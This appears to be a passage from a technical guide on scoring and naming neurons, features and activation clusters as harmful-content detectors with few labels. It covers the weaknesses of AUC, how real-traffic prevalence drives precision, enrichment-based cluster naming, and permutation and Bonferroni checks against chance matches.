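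Real labelling mistakes may not be random, since a class that is too broad usually takes in related things, as "animal" does. The tests were therefore repeated on an image classifier with real broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of English words arranged by meaning. The scores that passed with random changes passed again, and AUC and mean difference still failed the missing labels test.

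### Why AUC and mean difference fail

To see why, suppose only 100 of 100,000 messages belong to the class, and a perfect unit has an activation of 1 on those messages and 0 on all others. The table shows how each score changes when someone deletes 50 of the labels or adds 100 false ones.

| Score | Correct labels | 50 labels deleted | 100 false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
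| Recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| AUC | 1.00 | 0.9997 | 0.75 |
| Mean difference | 1.00 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |

After the deletion, the unit fires on 50 messages that now count as negatives. AUC and mean difference average over all 99,950 negatives, so these 50 hardly affect either score. But they make up half of the messages the unit fires on, so precision drops to 0.50.

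Suppose instead that the labels are correct but the unit is too broad, firing, for example, on 50 messages that incite violence and 50 news reports about riots. The calculation is the same, so the unit would have an AUC of 0.9997 even though half of its detections would be false positives.

AUC works better when the class is common. If the class covers half of all inputs, deleting half the labels lowers the AUC of a perfect unit from 1 to about 0.83. This suggests including many near-miss negatives in small samples. Fifty riot reports would change the AUC a lot among 100 negatives but barely among 99,950. The resulting AUC measures how well the unit handles difficult cases, not how well it would handle ordinary traffic.

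In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues tested how much the choice of score matters, using units with known meanings, mostly output neurons of classifiers. They scored every combination of unit and label and measured how consistently the correct combinations ranked highest, with 1 as a perfect result. Averaged over ten settings, correlation reached 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, the AUPRC that passed the sanity checks 0.84, F1 and IoU 0.81 each, AUC 0.76, and mean difference 0.70.

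The scores differed most when labels overlapped. On an image classifier with 1,000 separate classes, nearly every score did well, and mean difference reached 0.999. The researchers then added 400 broader categories, along with units for them. Mean difference fell to 0.19 and AUC fell from 0.94 to 0.81, while correlation fell only from 1.00 to 0.94. Harmful-content policies often have similarly overlapping classes, such as threats within violent speech. However, output neurons may differ from units deeper in a network, and the researchers caution against relying too strongly on this comparison.

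The detector's version of AUPRC did even worse than mean difference in the overlapping case, at 0.11, probably because AUPRC starts high for common classes. If 40% of inputs are animals, even a random unit gets about 0.40 for "animal". This doesn't affect a team that compares many units for one class on one sample, since all the units have the same starting level. The problem can arise when the team compares several classes for the same unit.

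Insensitivity to missing labels can also help. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) tests a neuron's description by generating images from the description and comparing the neuron's activations on them with its activations on ordinary photographs. Some of the photographs may also show the described thing, although they are labelled as negatives. These photographs hardly change AUC or mean difference, but each strong activation on one would count as an error under F1.

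In this setup, the two scores clearly separated correct descriptions from random ones. For output neurons of ResNet18, another image classifier, the average AUC was 0.98 for the right class and 0.47 for a random one. The scores seem adequate for rejecting wildly wrong descriptions, but this result does not show that they can reject one that is slightly too narrow. *LINE* (2026), a newer method for describing neurons, uses the same two scores.

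Safety teams face the same problem of hidden positives when they use unlabelled traffic as their negatives. If a team has labelled only 50 of 100 harmful messages and a unit fires on exactly those 100, the unit's precision appears to be 50% when it is really 100%. Its AUC would be almost unaffected. A sensible procedure is to use AUC to discard poor units and then label the messages on which the remaining units fire, since precision depends on those messages. But using only those messages biases other scores. Even correlation failed the extra labels test when half the inputs were chosen because they activated the unit strongly.

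### Precision at the prevalence of real traffic

The earlier formula for precision at a prevalence $p$ is easier to work with in terms of odds, meaning the number of correct alarms per false one:

$$\frac{\text{precision}}{1-\text{precision}} = \frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false positive rate}}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first fraction on the right describes the unit and the second describes the traffic.

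Suppose a unit fires on 90% of harmful inputs and 1% of harmless ones. The ratio of correct to false alarms is the ratio of these rates, 90, multiplied by the ratio of harmful to harmless inputs. On a balanced sample, the second ratio is 1, so there are 90 correct alarms for each false one and the precision is 98.9%. If 0.1% of traffic is harmful, the second ratio is 1/999 and the precision is about 8%. In a million messages, the unit would correctly flag 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones, along with 9,990 harmless ones.

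| Share of harmful inputs | Precision | F1 | Correlation | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98.9% | 0.94 | 0.89 | 0.945 |
| 1% | 47.6% | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.945 |
| 0.1% | 8.3% | 0.15 | 0.27 | 0.945 |

The table scores the unit only on whether it fires. F1 and correlation fall along with precision, but AUC doesn't change. For the unit to be correct half the times it fires at a prevalence of 0.1%, it would need a false positive rate of about 0.09% at the same recall, roughly one-eleventh of its current rate.

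Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, tested the formula on real financial data. They ran the same detector of sudden price movements on three sets of dates and compared its alarms with official calendars of economic announcements. On scheduled central bank meeting dates, every date was a true event, so precision had to be 100%. On the first Fridays of each month, 82% of which had a jobs report, precision was 91%. On a broad range of working days, about 10% of which had an inflation report, it was 18.3%.

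Averaging the first two results would have given an estimate of 95.5%, while the formula predicted 17.7%. The central bank dates could not have revealed the problem because they contained no negatives, which are needed to estimate the false positive rate. A labelled sample with many positives and only a handful of negatives provides little more information about that rate.

The formula assumes that recall and the false positive rate are the same in the sample and in real traffic. *PhreshPhish* (2025), which presents a dataset of phishing websites, notes that neither depends on prevalence for a given detector. That is true if only the proportions change, but often the content changes too. The price detector caught 90% of the events in the first set of dates but only about two-thirds in the third, and Huang and colleagues used the separate recall figures in their predictions.

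The kind of negatives can matter as much as their number. One detector in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* had an AUC of 0.879. At an attack rate of 2%, its precision was 11.7% when all the negatives were ordinary, 7.6% when 27% were hard cases, and 3.9% when all were hard cases. In the mixed set, the detector raised about 12 false alerts for every correct one, and its estimated precision fell to 0.4% at an attack rate of 0.1%.

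A team therefore needs to estimate recall from labelled positives, the false positive rate from negatives that resemble its traffic, and prevalence separately. To make the sample reflect real traffic, it can give each negative more weight instead of discarding positives. For the detector with the AUC of 0.879, discarding positives made the uncertainty range at a 2% attack rate about two and a half times as wide as weighting did. Discarding most of the positives would be especially wasteful when a team has only a few dozen.

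*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) proposes reporting precision together with the prevalence it assumes when evaluating systems that protect people from impersonation in video and voice calls. It also proposes reporting the share of harmless conversations that the system doesn't interrupt, since a system could prevent every attack by interrupting every call.

### Units with large activations

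Another problem with mean activation difference is that it depends on the scale of a unit's activations. Suppose unit A averages 50 on harmful messages and 45 on harmless ones, with a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. Unit B averages 1.2 and 0.2, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. The difference is 5 for A and 1 for B, so A ranks higher, even though its activations on the two groups overlap heavily and B's hardly overlap. If the activations are normally distributed, the AUC is about 0.57 for A and 0.99 for B.

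The scale of a unit's activations is often arbitrary. In a network with ReLU neurons, doubling a neuron's bias and incoming weights while halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged but doubles the neuron's mean difference. Searching thousands of units by raw mean difference therefore tends to return those with large activations, whatever they respond to.

Kopf and colleagues avoid this by dividing the difference by the standard deviation on the negatives:

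$$\frac{\bar a_+-\bar a_-}{\sigma_-}$$

This gives 0.25 for unit A and 3.3 for unit B. Extreme values can still distort it. If the highest activation in the toy table were 81 instead of 8.1, the normalised difference would rise from 0.69 to 8.8 and the correlation from 0.34 to 0.49. The AUC would stay at 0.73, because it uses only the order of the activations.

Dividing by the spread of the negatives can also give misleading scores for dictionary features, which are inactive on most inputs. If a feature fires equally strongly on 3 of 20 positives and on none of 50 negatives, its standard deviation on the negatives is zero, so the normalised difference is infinite, although the feature misses 85% of the class. Correlation divides by the spread over all 70 inputs and gives a more reasonable 0.33.

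## Naming clusters with a few labels

When a team compares thousands of units with a few dozen labels, some units match the labels by chance. Clustering reduces the number of comparisons. An algorithm first groups inputs or units by their activations, which requires no labels, so it can use millions of unlabelled messages. The team then uses its labels only to decide what each group represents. This approach works only if the groups correspond to the classes in the policy.

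### Clustering inputs by their activations

Dalvi, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT*, wanted to know how BERT, an early language model from Google, groups words, without deciding in advance what to look for. They followed three steps:

1. They ran 250,000 news sentences through the network and recorded a layer's activations for each word. To keep the computation feasible, they dropped grammatical words, words that occurred only once and words that occurred more than ten times, which left about 210,000 of roughly five million words.
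2. They started with every word as its own cluster and kept merging the two clusters whose merger added least to the spread within clusters, until 1,000 remained.
3. They showed people the words in a cluster, with the sentences they came from, and asked whether the words had something in common and what to call it.

Three annotators examined 279 randomly chosen clusters from the final layer and judged 87.1% of them meaningful. One cluster contained decimal numbers used as percentages, and another contained those used for sums of money. A third contained "housekeeper" and "nanny" along with "mothers" and "aunt", even where the sentence did not indicate the housekeeper's or nanny's sex.

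Dalvi and colleagues also compared the clusters with existing categories, and counted a match if 90% of a cluster's words belonged to the category. Parts of speech matched the most clusters, but still only 30%. So a cluster can make sense to a reader without matching a predefined category, such as a class in a content policy.

A safety team usually wants clusters of messages rather than words. To group whole sentences, *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (2024) also clusters the activations of a special token that represents the sentence. In chat models, the choice of token can change what the clusters mean. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), activations at the end of the user's instruction cluster mainly by whether the request is harmful, while those at a later position cluster by whether the model refuses. A team that reads the later position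 could therefore name a cluster of refused requests "harmful" even though it includes harmless ones.

The merging procedure needs about 400 GB of memory for 200,000 words. Its memory use grows with the square of the number of items, so a million messages would take about 10 TB. K-means needs less memory. It starts from K random centres, assigns each input to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its inputs, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. *Scaling up Discovery of Latent Concepts in Deep NLP Models* (Hawasly, Dalvi and Durrani, 2023) found that k-means was much more efficient than the merging procedure and produced concepts of similar quality.

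A language model can also name the clusters, with some risk. In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) first had students name 500 clusters of programming symbols, then had a language model do it. When the model received the symbols without the surrounding code, it mistook a "<" that marked a constraint on a type for an opening bracket. Harmful content has the same problem, since a list of frequent words such as "burn", "house" and "tonight" fits both threats and crime reports. People have to label whole messages under the policy before a team can trust the name.

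### Majority votes and enrichment

The simplest way to name a cluster of messages is to label a few random members and take a majority vote. If 80% of a cluster belongs to one of two classes, three labels give the right name with probability

$$0.8^3 + 3\times 0.8^2\times 0.2 = 0.896$$

or about 90%. Five labels raise this to 94%. In a cluster split 60 to 40, five labels get it right only 68% of the time.

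The vote fails when the class is rare. Suppose a million messages contain 1,000 harmful ones, a prevalence of 0.1%, and clustering produces these (invented) groups:

| Cluster | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful | Enrichment | True majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats and crime reports | 2,000 | 400 | 20% | 200 | harmless |
| Insults | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 10 | harmless |
| Copies of one threat | 50 | 45 | 90% | 900 | harmful |
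| Everything else | 987,950 | 455 | 0.05% | 0.5 | harmless |

The first cluster holds 40% of all the harmful messages, but a vote among three labels would name it harmful only 10% of the time, and a vote among five only 6%. More labels make this worse because the vote becomes more likely to match the majority of the cluster, which is harmless. Even with every message labelled, the vote would find just 45 of the 1,000 harmful messages.

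A better rule uses enrichment, which compares the share of harmful messages in the cluster with their share overall:

$$\text{enrichment} = \frac{P(\text{harmful}\mid\text{cluster})}{P(\text{harmful})} = \frac{P(\text{cluster}\mid\text{harmful})}{P(\text{cluster})}$$

If the team flags every cluster with an enrichment above 100, it flags 2,050 messages, of which 445 are harmful. This gives a recall of 44.5% and a precision of about 22%, which is too imprecise for automatic removal, but reviewers would find one harmful message in every five they read instead of one in a thousand.

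The right-hand version of the formula is useful when labels are scarce because it needs no labels from inside the cluster. A team with 50 known positives can run them through the network and count how many fall into each cluster. If 20 of them fall into a cluster that holds 0.2% of ordinary traffic, the enrichment is 0.4/0.002, or 200. This assumes that the 50 positives are typical of the class. If the team found them by searching for the word "kill", they will be concentrated in the clusters that contain that word.

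Labelling random members of each cluster requires more labels: at ten per cluster, 1,000 clusters would need 10,000. Ten labels would include at least one positive 89% of the time in the 20% cluster, compared with 1% of the time in a cluster with the average rate of harm. But among 1,000 average clusters, about ten would show a positive by chance.

Judging a cluster by its enrichment also requires setting a minimum count and checking the actual share of harmful messages. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a cluster of two messages, one of them harmful, has an enrichment of 500. At the same prevalence, a cluster with an enrichment of 5 is still 99.5% harmless.

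### Naming units after unsupervised training

Researchers have long used a similar procedure to name the units of networks trained without labels. In *Unsupervised learning of digit recognition using spike-timing-dependent plasticity*, Diehl and Cook (2015) trained a network modelled loosely on the brain on the MNIST handwritten digits. Its neurons competed to respond, so each came to specialise in a typical shape. After training, they labelled each neuron with the digit to which it responded most strongly on average, and classified each new image as the digit whose neurons had the highest average response. Accuracy was 82.9% with 100 neurons and 95.0% with 6,400. However, they used the labels of all 60,000 training images to name the neurons.

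Khacef, Rodriguez and Miramond (2020), in *Improving Self-Organizing Maps with Unsupervised Feature Extraction*, needed only 1% of those labels, or about 600. A self-organising map is a grid of units, each holding a typical example, and training moves the best-matching unit and its neighbours on the grid closer to each input. A unit's activation $a$ is higher the closer an input is to its typical example. To name unit $u$, the procedure finds the most active unit for each labelled input, divides $u$'s activation by that unit's activation, averages the result within each class and picks the class with the highest average:

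$$\text{name}(u) = \arg\max_c \frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{i\in c}\frac{a_u(i)}{a_{\text{best}}(i)}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of labelled inputs in class $c$. With 256 units, there were only about 2.3 labels per unit, but every labelled image contributed something to every unit's averages. The map recognised 90.9% of test digits when it worked on raw pixels, and 96.9% when it worked on the activations of an autoencoder that had also learned without labels. A network trained on all the labels reached 99.0%. Most of the improvement over raw pixels therefore came from better activations, with no increase in labels.

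Khacef, Gripon and Miramond (2020), in *GPU-based Self-Organizing Maps for Post-Labeled Few-Shot Unsupervised Learning*, labelled a self-organizing map using as little as one label per class. The map classified photographs from five classes correctly 71.5% of the time with one label per class and 82.2% with five. The underlying network had learned only from labelled photographs of other classes. Unlabelled photographs partly made up for missing labels. Three labels per class with 250 unlabelled photographs worked as well as five labels per class with 25.

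The classes in both of Khacef's experiments were about equally common, so the results are weak evidence about rare ones. The naming rule works better for rare classes than a majority vote because it divides by the number of examples in each class. If a unit responds with 1 to everything in the cluster of threats and crime reports and with 0 to everything else, its average response is 0.40 on harmful messages and 0.0016 on harmless ones, so it gets the name "harmful". But the unit for the insults cluster would get the same name, although 99% of those messages are harmless. For a rare class, a team has to require a large ratio between the two averages, not just pick the higher one.

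### Grouping units instead of inputs

Researchers can also cluster the units of a language model. In *NEAT*, Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025) looked for neurons linked to hate speech and gender in GPT-2 Large, an older OpenAI model. They ranked individual neurons first and tried clustering as a side experiment.

For hate speech, they ran 2,000 hateful Wikipedia comments through the model and averaged the final layer's activations into a single "concept vector". They fed this vector back into the model as if it were an input, set each neuron to zero in turn, and added up how much the probabilities of a list of hate-related words changed:

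$$E_u = \sum_{t\in T}\left|\log p_{-u}(t)-\log p(t)\right|$$

Here $T$ is the word list and $p_{-u}$ is the probability with neuron $u$ switched off. Testing $n$ neurons on $m$ sentences separately takes about $n\times m$ runs, while using the concept vector takes about $n$. For GPT-2 Large, which has about 184,000 neurons, this reduces the number of runs from roughly 370 million to 184,000, plus 2,000 to compute the vector.

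Kavuri and colleagues then switched off the ten highest-ranked neurons and asked the model to predict the last word of ten of the hateful comments. The average probability of the correct word fell to about 0.000005, while the lowest average for seven other ways of choosing ten neurons was 0.007. This shows that the neurons affect the model's predictions, but not that they have much to do with hate. The correct word typically dropped to around 15,000th place in a vocabulary of about 50,000, as one would expect if the model had stopped working altogether, and they did not test harmless text. The concept vector is also an average of hateful comments with nothing subtracted, so it includes whatever those comments share with any other English text.

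The gender experiment is more convincing because it compared the effects on men and women. Kavuri and colleagues chose neurons that affected words for one sex more than words for the other, and tested whether the model could identify the sex of a biography's subject. Switching off 11 "male" neurons cut accuracy on men from 98.4% to 5.0%, while accuracy on women rose from 95.1% to 99.2%. Switching off 11 "female" neurons cut accuracy on women to 2.9%, while accuracy on men was 96.5%. In a separate test on Indian stereotypes, the model originally preferred the stereotypical sentence in 61.3% of 561 pairs, and switching off one neuron of each kind reduced this to 50.6%. A model choosing at random would also score about 50%, so this result is weaker evidence that the bias is gone.

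Clustering the neurons worked badly. Kavuri and colleagues grouped neurons with k-means, using only each neuron's activation on the concept vector, and switched off the whole cluster with the highest average effect. They tried this only for gender. Every setting lowered accuracy for both sexes, down to 16.8% for men and 9.7% for women with 100 clusters, probably because neurons with similar activations on a single input can behave quite differently on others.

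Grouping neurons by behaviour requires their activations on many inputs. A team can correlate each pair of neurons over unlabelled traffic, put strongly correlated ones in the same cluster and average their standardised activations into one score. Testing clusters instead of single neurons also reduces the number of chance matches. In GPT-2 Large, about one neuron unrelated to the harmful content should rank all ten positives above all ten negatives by chance. With 1,000 clusters, the chance that at least one unrelated cluster does so is about 0.5%.

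A neuron with several functions fits poorly into one group. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) had AI agents break down the texts that activate a neuron most and cluster the resulting descriptions. They found about five meanings per neuron in Llama-3.1-8B and between two and three in two smaller models, though these counts depend on how finely the agents divide the descriptions. *NeurFlow* (2025) accounts for neurons with several functions in image networks by splitting the images that activate each neuron into groups before comparing neurons.

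Directions for different kinds of harm may also be too alike to sort into groups. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as weapons and employment scams, with ten prompts for each. In nearly every layer, one shared direction accounted for at least 95% of the variation among the probes, so a clustering algorithm would have little to separate. Some of this similarity may reflect something the harms have in common, but the harmless prompts came from a different dataset, so the probes could also have learned to tell the two datasets apart.

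### How many clusters to use

There is no reliable formula for the number of clusters. Dalvi and colleagues chose 1,000 by trial and error, to avoid both huge and tiny clusters, after two standard methods gave unreliable results. The elbow method looks for the point after which extra clusters barely reduce the spread, and the silhouette score compares how close each item is to its own cluster and to the nearest other one. Sharma and colleagues found no clear elbow either and used 350 clusters. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) uses the silhouette score, but for the much smaller task of grouping the images that activate a single neuron.

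Isolating rare classes requires many clusters. If K clusters are about the same size, each holds about 1/K of the traffic, so a class with a prevalence of 0.05% can fill a whole cluster only when K is at least about 2,000. With 100 clusters, the class would make up at most about 5% of any cluster. K-means tends to produce clusters of similar size, according to *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery* (2026), which groups stretches of recorded speech into words. Since a few words are very common and most are rare, methods that build clusters by merging neighbours recovered the vocabulary better than k-means in all three languages tested.

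The merging rule that Dalvi and colleagues used can still swallow rare groups. Merging clusters A and B, with centres $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, increases the spread by

$$\frac{|A|\,|B|}{|A|+|B|}\,\lVert \mu_A-\mu_B\rVert^2$$

For two clusters a given distance apart, the penalty for merging is about 5 units if they have 5 and 1,000 members, but 250 if they have 500 each. Small clusters therefore merge early unless they are far from all the others.

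More clusters also need more labels. In the photograph experiment by Khacef, Gripon and Miramond, a map of 25 units worked best with one label per class and a map of 100 units with three or five, because a larger map had more wrongly named units. Merging clusters partly solves this, since it produces a tree in which every large cluster divides into smaller ones. Annotators in Dalvi and colleagues' study found that 76% of the clusters they checked still made sense when combined with their nearest neighbour in the tree. A team can start with a few large clusters, find the enriched ones and use more labels only on their branches.

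### Clusters that change between runs

K-means begins from random centres and can settle on different clusters each time. Suppose that a second run moves 1,500 of the 2,000 messages in the cluster of threats and crime reports, including 300 of the 400 harmful ones, into a cluster with 3,500 harmless news stories. The new cluster is 6% harmful, with an enrichment of 60. A rule that flags clusters with an enrichment above 100 would flag these messages after the first run but not the second. Merging has no random start, but a different sample of traffic can change its clusters in the same way.

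A team can check for this by repeating the clustering with new starting points and new samples, and comparing each important cluster with its closest match in the other runs. A suitable measure is the intersection over union, which here is 1,500 shared messages out of 5,500 in either cluster, or 0.27. That is too low for the name to carry over. Sharma and colleagues tested a different kind of stability by rewriting programs without changing what they do, and concluded that the clusters largely survived, but this result does not cover random starts. Storing labels with the messages instead of the clusters lets the team rename the clusters after a new run without labelling again.

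## What a small sample can and cannot establish

A score from a few dozen labelled examples would have been different with another few dozen. If a team picked the unit in advance, it can use standard formulas to estimate how large the error could be. If it searched thousands of units and kept the best one, the score is probably too high, because the search favours units that scored well by chance.

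### The error on one unit

Suppose a unit fires on all ten positives in a sample. If its true recall over the whole class is $R$, it fires on ten random positives with probability $R^{10}$. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is the recall at which this probability drops to 2.5%:

$$R^{10} = 0.025 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R = 0.69$$

So a unit that fires on all ten positives in a sample could still miss three in ten positives in general. The next table shows the interval for a unit that fires on 80% of the positives in samples of different sizes.

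| Positives | Unit fires on | 95% interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 44–97% |
| 20 | 16 | 56–94% |
| 50 | 40 | 66–90% |
| 100 | 80 | 71–87% |

Estimating the false positive rate takes far more examples, because the rate has to be so low. If a unit fires on none of $n$ harmless messages, its true rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. The team therefore needs 300 messages without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. If there is one false alarm, the 0.1% bound takes about 4,700 messages. Showing that the rate is no higher than the 0.09% in the earlier example would take about 3,300 harmless messages without a false alarm. The team can draw these messages from ordinary traffic and label only the ones on which the unit fires.

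For the AUC, the usual approximation is the Hanley–McNeil formula for the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the true value:

$$\text{SE}^2 = \frac{A(1-A)+(n_+-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_--1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_+\,n_-}$$

$A$ is the AUC, and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positives and negatives. $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ estimates the chance that two random positives both score higher than a random negative. $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$ estimates the chance that a random positive scores higher than two random negatives.

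An AUC of 0.90 from ten positives and ten negatives has a standard error of about 0.074. Using 1,000 negatives only lowers it to about 0.065, and adding more would barely help. If the ten positives happen to be unusually easy to distinguish, the AUC will tend to be too high however many negatives they are compared with. Using 40 positives with the 1,000 negatives lowers the standard error to 0.033. These figures come from a formula that assumes a particular shape for the distribution of activations, and it is only a rough guide for samples this small. With ten of each, for example, two standard errors either side of 0.90 would run from 0.75 to 1.05, but an AUC cannot exceed 1.

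All these figures are valid only if the examples are random draws from the class and from the traffic. They don't include errors caused by how a team picked its examples.

### How many units match by luck

Now suppose a team searches 10,000 units that have nothing to do with the class, using five positives and five negatives. For each unit, any five of the ten messages are equally likely to get the five highest activations. There are 252 ways to choose five messages out of ten, so the chance that a unit ranks all the positives above all the negatives is 1 in 252. About 40 of the 10,000 units will do so. In general, the chance is

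$$\frac{1}{\binom{n_++n_-}{n_+}}$$

| Positives | Negatives | Chance for one irrelevant unit | Expected among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 in 252 | 40 |
| 10 | 10 | 1 in 184,756 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 50 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.003 |

If the team also accepts units whose activations are lower on all the positives, these numbers double.

Extra negatives make it much easier to rule out luck, although they barely improve the estimate of the AUC. With five positives and 50 negatives, a perfect ranking is very unlikely to be due to chance, even after a search of 10,000 units. But the unit's recall could still be as low as 48%, because it was tested on only five positives.

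The calculation assumes that the examples are independent. If ten positives are really five threats and a reworded copy of each, and the negatives also come in pairs, the chance of a lucky ranking is close to 1 in 252 rather than 1 in 184,756. The units don't have to be independent of each other for the expected number of lucky matches to hold. When many units behave alike, most searches have no lucky matches and a few have a great many.

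The other assumption is that no two activations are equal, which is false for dictionary features because most of them are zero on most inputs. An irrelevant feature that fires on a random 1% of messages has almost no chance of firing on all five positives. But in a dictionary of 65,536 such features, about 250 will fire on exactly two of ten positives and none of ten negatives, and about seven will fire on exactly three positives and no negatives. All of these have 100% precision in the sample. A team that ranks features by precision will therefore find many irrelevant ones at the top of its list by chance, so it should also require each feature to fire on a minimum number of positives.

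*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a neuroscience experiment with the same problem. Researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations, and the standard analyses of the time found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper points out that probes and even causal methods, like sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible results on networks with random weights, and argues that researchers should test findings against explicit alternatives. For example, a team could repeat its whole search on an untrained copy of the network. If the best unit there scores just as well, training did not produce the match. The match could still be a real association, since even random weights pass on some information about which words a message contains.

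### Ruling out luck

The simplest protection is a separate confirmation set. The team divides its labels in two, searches with one half, and scores only the chosen unit on the other. An irrelevant unit that won the search by luck has a 1 in 252 chance of perfectly ranking five new positives and five new negatives. If the team tests all 40 lucky units instead, it should expect 0.16 of them to succeed again. A single search on all 20 examples would leave an expected 0.05 lucky units, so splitting makes it slightly harder to rule out luck, but it gives the team a fair estimate of how good the chosen unit is. The confirmation set works only once, because a team that tries another unit whenever the first scores poorly is using that set to search.

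A permutation test uses all the examples at once and measures how well the best unit would do if there were nothing to find:

1. Search all the units with the real labels and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples, which breaks any real link, then repeat the whole search and record the best score again.
3. Do this 1,000 times or so.
4. Calculate the share of shuffles whose best score was at least as high as the real one. This is the p-value, and a small one means that luck is an unlikely explanation.

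With 10,000 unrelated units and five examples of each kind, almost every shuffle of the labels leaves at least one unit that ranks the examples perfectly, so even a unit that is perfect on the real labels has a p-value of about 1. With ten examples of each kind, about 5% of shuffles do, so the p-value is about 0.05. The test accounts for ties and similar units because the same ties and similarities are present in every shuffled search. If some examples are copies of each other, the team has to shuffle them as a group.

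A team can also calculate a p-value for each unit and correct for the number of units. The Bonferroni correction divides the usual cutoff of 0.05 by that number, which gives 0.000005 for 10,000 units. A unit that ranks all ten positives above all ten negatives has a p-value of 0.0000054, slightly above the cutoff. Eleven of each would be enough, and the 1.3 million neurons of the largest Gemma 3 model would require 14 of each. The number of labels needed to rule out luck therefore grows slowly with the number of units, at least for a unit that ranks them perfectly.

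Bonferroni is strict because it is designed to avoid even one false match. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is often better for a shortlist that people will check anyway. It sorts the p-values and finds the longest list on which the expected share of false matches stays below a chosen level. For example, if 40 of 10,000 units have p-values below 0.0004, about four would be that low by chance, so a team willing to accept 10% false matches can keep all 40.

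Resampling tests whether a slightly different sample would have led the team to select a different unit. The team draws a new sample of the same size from its own examples, with some repeated and others left out, then searches again. It repeats this many times and counts how often the search selects the same unit. A unit selected only 30 times out of 100 is not a clear choice. Frequent selection does not rule out luck, however, because a unit that ranks every positive example above every negative one in the full sample also does so in every resample, even if it has nothing to do with the class.

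### Why the best score falls on new data

A unit's score in the sample depends partly on how well the unit tracks harmful content and partly on luck. Picking the unit with the highest score selects for both, but the luck doesn't carry over to new examples.

Suppose 1,000 units each have a true recall of 70%. The chance that a given unit fires on all ten positives in a sample is $0.7^{10}$, or 2.8%, so about 28 units will have a measured recall of 100%. On new positives, those units will still average 70%.

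The drop from sample recall to true recall is smaller when some units really are better. If 990 units have a true recall of 50% and ten have a true recall of 90%, about one of the weak units and three or four of the good ones will fire on all ten positives. The average true recall of these four or five units is about 81%, well above the typical unit's 50% but well below the 100% measured in the sample. Searching more units makes the drop larger if it mainly adds weak ones, and using more positives makes it smaller.

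### Concept Induction: testing labels on fresh images

A series of studies from Kansas State University shows how a confirmation set works. In *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) trained an image network to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens and streets, and set out to label the 64 neurons of a late layer.

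Two groups of images were collected for each neuron, those that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to at most 20%. A logic program then searched about two million categories taken from Wikipedia for a description that fitted the first group but not the second. This search, called Concept Induction, returned "cross walk" for neuron 1.

One study treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on images from a Google search for the label. It used 80% of these images for confirmation, and confirmed a label if the neuron fired on at least 80% of that set. Neuron 1 fired on 165 of 186 crosswalk images (88.7%), so its label passed. The study used the remaining 20% of images for a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether activations tend to rank higher on one group of images than on another. This amounts to testing whether the AUC differs from 0.5.

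*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2024) compares three sources of labels for the same layer. One, CLIP-Dissect, picks labels from 20,000 common English words using a model trained on images and text. Another, the language model GPT-4, was given lists of the objects in two groups of images and prompted to name the difference between the groups.

| Source of labels | Neurons with a confirmed label, out of 64 | Also passed the Mann–Whitney test at p < 0.05 |
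|---|---|---|
| Concept Induction | 20 | 19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 |

GPT-4 did best by number of neurons, but it gave many neurons the same label. Dalal and colleagues prefer Concept Induction, partly because it produced more distinct labels.

Because the confirmation step had already reduced the candidates to 20, the correction for many comparisons costs little. Bonferroni would require a p-value below 0.0025, and 17 of the 20 Concept Induction labels meet that. These labels are clearly not the product of luck, but many of them would make poor detectors:

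| Label | Fires on new images of it | Fires on other images | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain and bushes | 100% | 25% | < 0.00001 |
| Crosswalk | 91% | 29% | < 0.00001 |
| Central reservation | 98% | 85% | < 0.00001 |
| Slope | 91% | 69% | 0.02 |
| Building | 81% | 73% | 0.10 |

The neuron for central reservations, the strips that divide the two sides of a motorway, fires on 85% of images found with other labels. Its p-value is still tiny because its activations are usually higher on images found with the matching label, and the test used hundreds of images. A p-value measures the evidence against chance, not the size of the difference. The result for "slope", for example, corresponds to an AUC of only about 0.60.

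These percentages appear to count any activation above zero as firing. The 2023 paper states a threshold of 80% of the neuron's maximum activation, but the average activations it reports are too low for that. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) gives the same percentages for activations above zero.

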